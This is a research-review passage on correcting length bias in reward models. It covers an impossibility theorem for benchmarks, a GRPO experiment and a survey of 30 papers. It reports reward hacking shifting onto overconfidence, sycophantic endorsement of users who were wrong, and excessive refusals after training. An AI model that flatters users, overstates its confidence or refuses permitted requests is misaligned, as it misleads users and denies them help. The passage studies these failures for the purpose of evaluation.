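### Why a fixed benchmark can't tell them apart

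Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed evaluation dataset can always distinguish these four outcomes, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the dataset. This includes accuracy on RewardBench, the correlation between score and length, and any combination of such measures.

The proof changes only the starting policy, keeping the dataset, reward model and correction fixed. In the example below, length, confidence and quality each have a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. The true reward is quality, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three features. The correction removes length from this sum. The features are uncorrelated in the evaluation dataset, but among each starting policy's answers, length has the correlations shown.

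| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in average confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The changes follow from the two covariance formulas. The evaluation dataset does not depend on the starting policy, so each benchmark score is the same in all four rows, but the outcomes differ.

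In the published proof, confidence falls after the correction. The example reverses the sign of one correlation, so confidence rises instead. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution. This is broader than the word's usual meaning, since a policy that relies less on a spurious feature has not really substituted that feature for length.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. In practice, benchmark scores partly predict how training turns out. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimized policies against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and how well the policies turned out was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. These correlations are strong enough to help choose between reward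 models, but too weak to show that a particular correction worked.

The proof also requires that the evaluation answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, an evaluator can weight each answer in proportion to exp(r / β) within its prompt and estimate the trained policy's averages. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on batches of the policy's own answers, so with quality ratings for those answers they could have made a rough estimate this way. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

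The choice of fitting data can also matter. In a simulation where the score contained the square of the targeted feature, Lamparth and colleagues changed only that feature's average in the fitting data, from 0 to −1.5. The fitted coefficient went from 1.0 to −1.4, and the outcome changed from harmful substitution to success with a side effect.

### Measuring the trained policies

The same paper also shows that an evaluator can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring true reward and every listed spurious feature in the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which are based on the averages of these quantities. The result is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure.

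The theory requires the evaluator to know the true reward, or have a good stand-in for it, and to declare in advance which features are spurious. No feature may duplicate another, and each must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Even the number of exclamation marks fails this last condition, since a very short answer has no room for many. The theory also assumes that each policy is exactly optimal for its reward, which real training only approximates, and it covers only averages. A policy that became overconfident on half its prompts and underconfident on the other half could therefore look unchanged.

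Length doesn't clearly belong on the list, because the strict definition of a spurious feature excludes any feature that still predicts true reward. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and say their method will therefore miss some substitution.

They recommend repeating the test at several strengths between zero and full correction to find out whether an overcorrection is merely too large or has removed information about quality. Some partial strength should give a higher true reward than no correction only in the first case. Huang and colleagues' DPO runs at different values of γ resemble this test, with the length-controlled win rate in place of true reward. That win rate was highest at full strength, which is evidence against overcorrection by that measure. But they didn't report confidence or any other spurious feature besides length, so the runs can't rule out substitution.

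LOWESS calibration isn't linear, so the guarantee of a zero coefficient doesn't hold for it. The four outcomes still apply because they depend only on the trained policies.

### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in an actual training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The reward was

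r − λ · tokens / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, a hedge of ten tokens costs 0.8 points. They ran each setting with four random seeds, twelve runs in all.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. They also used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The discrimination row in the table shows how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

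| Measure (Lamparth and colleagues) | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Without a penalty, training barely changed confidence or accuracy. With the larger penalty, answers became shorter, stated confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell sharply, while MMLU accuracy held steady. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, which an evaluation of only length and MMLU would have missed.

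The loss of accuracy is clearer than the move toward confidence. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the drop is real but its size is very uncertain. The researchers didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after training, which would have supported their explanation directly. They also didn't measure refusals, though they consider an increase unlikely. These results come from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

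The experiment used a penalty fixed in advance, so it is only indirect evidence about regression residuals. A fitted correction subtracts roughly what length adds to the scores in its batch, which may be little for this reward model. Within prompts, its raw scores had a correlation of only 0.134 with length in the AlpacaEval experiment, and it already scored verbose correct solutions too low in Fein and colleagues' math test. The unpenalized policy's answers also grew by only 12 tokens, though a 256-token limit during training left little room for more. A penalty of 8 points per hundred tokens probably subtracts far more than length adds, and so rewards answers for being short. Calibration could create a weaker incentive of the same kind where a trend fitted across pooled prompts overcorrects within them, as it did in best-of-n selection.

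Other results suggest that optimization pressure can also move to biases other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that used the same type of penalty with PPO on three policies. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals, though this finding came from reading examples rather than measuring refusals. *Patterning in Practice*, which reweights preference data to reduce style bias, also had a problem with refusals. Accuracy on one group of safety pairs fell by 44 points because the method had given less weight to pairs in which a long, compliant answer beat a short refusal.

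### Length and sycophancy

A length correction might also affect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they're wrong. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labeled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behavior.

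Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This may be because agreeing takes less explanation than telling people why they were wrong. A reward that favors short answers could therefore also favor flattering ones. But when the researchers measured endorsement by a yes-or-no verdict that each model gave in a separate query, the difference was only 15 characters and not statistically clear.

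The association also doesn't show what would happen in training. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment. When a user challenged a correct answer, the policy switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without a penalty and 60% of the time at λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased the other as well, so removing a length bonus might instead reduce sycophancy.

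### Calibrating several features together

One response is to correct for other biases as well as length. Huang and colleagues' method works with any numerical feature, and they tested it on Markdown formatting by using the number of headers, list items and bold passages in place of length. Across the same 33 reward models, this correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 1.86 points, compared with 2.93 for length. They interpret the smaller gain as a sign that length bias is more widespread.

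The two gains probably overlap, because heavily formatted answers tend to be longer. Subtracting a formatting trend also lowers the scores of many long answers, and RewardBench tends to favor short ones. Some of the 1.86-point gain may therefore come from correcting for length. Huang and colleagues also applied the method to several features at once, but because of the overlap, the gain from a joint correction needn't equal the sum of the separate gains, or even exceed the larger one.

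Overlap also makes separate corrections unreliable. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of list items and nothing for length, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. A regression on length alone gives a slope of 0.5, because longer answers contain more lists. Subtracting that and then regressing on list items gives a slope of 0.75. After both steps, the score is

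0.25 · lists − 0.5 · length,

with both features in standard deviations. The reward now penalizes length, which it never did before. Correcting for lists first would have removed the whole formatting effect and left length alone. A joint regression finds the right coefficients, 0 for length and 1 for lists, and the order in which someone subtracts them then makes no difference. With LOWESS, a joint fit needs answers that are close in every feature at once, and those become scarce as the list of features grows.

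The theorem still applies to a perfect joint fit. The fit sets the coefficients to zero on the fitting data, but they can differ on the trained policy's answers, and the reward model may favor features that nobody listed. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) tested 17 candidate features of Skywork-Llama-8B and found ten that the model rewarded but a language model judge disfavored. These included an invented quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which few people would have thought to calibrate for. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise that even after a well-tested correction for several features, researchers should claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured.

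A joint correction can also remove more real quality than a correction for length alone, because confidence is sometimes justified and a list is often the clearest way to present steps. The zero-margin assumption must hold for each added feature, so quality must be unrelated to formatting and confidence as well as to length.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied their standard to 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning, most of them about length bias. None of the papers reported enough to establish a clean success.

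- Five papers' methods lowered the researchers' stand-in for true reward in at least one setting. These include the length balancing by Singhal and colleagues, Huang and colleagues' calibration, and Fein and colleagues' probe.
- Twelve reported better policies, but without measuring enough other features to rule out substitution. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* is in this group.
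- Thirteen didn't measure the effect of the correction on a policy's quality in a way that separates it from other changes.

Failing to meet the standard isn't evidence that a method doesn't work, since most of the papers predate its requirements. The evidence for the five failures also varies in strength. The cases against calibration and the probe rest on the best-of-64 experiment, where calibration's win rate was significantly below 50% for two of the five reward models, but by less than two points in both cases. For another method, a length penalty built into DPO, the original researchers considered the drop insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

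The survey is more persuasive about what researchers have not measured or reported. A few of the papers tracked length or refusals in the trained policy's answers, but none measured confidence. Huang and colleagues tested their DPO policies on eight other benchmarks but reported only the average, which could hide a loss on one type of task, similar to the one on TriviaQA.
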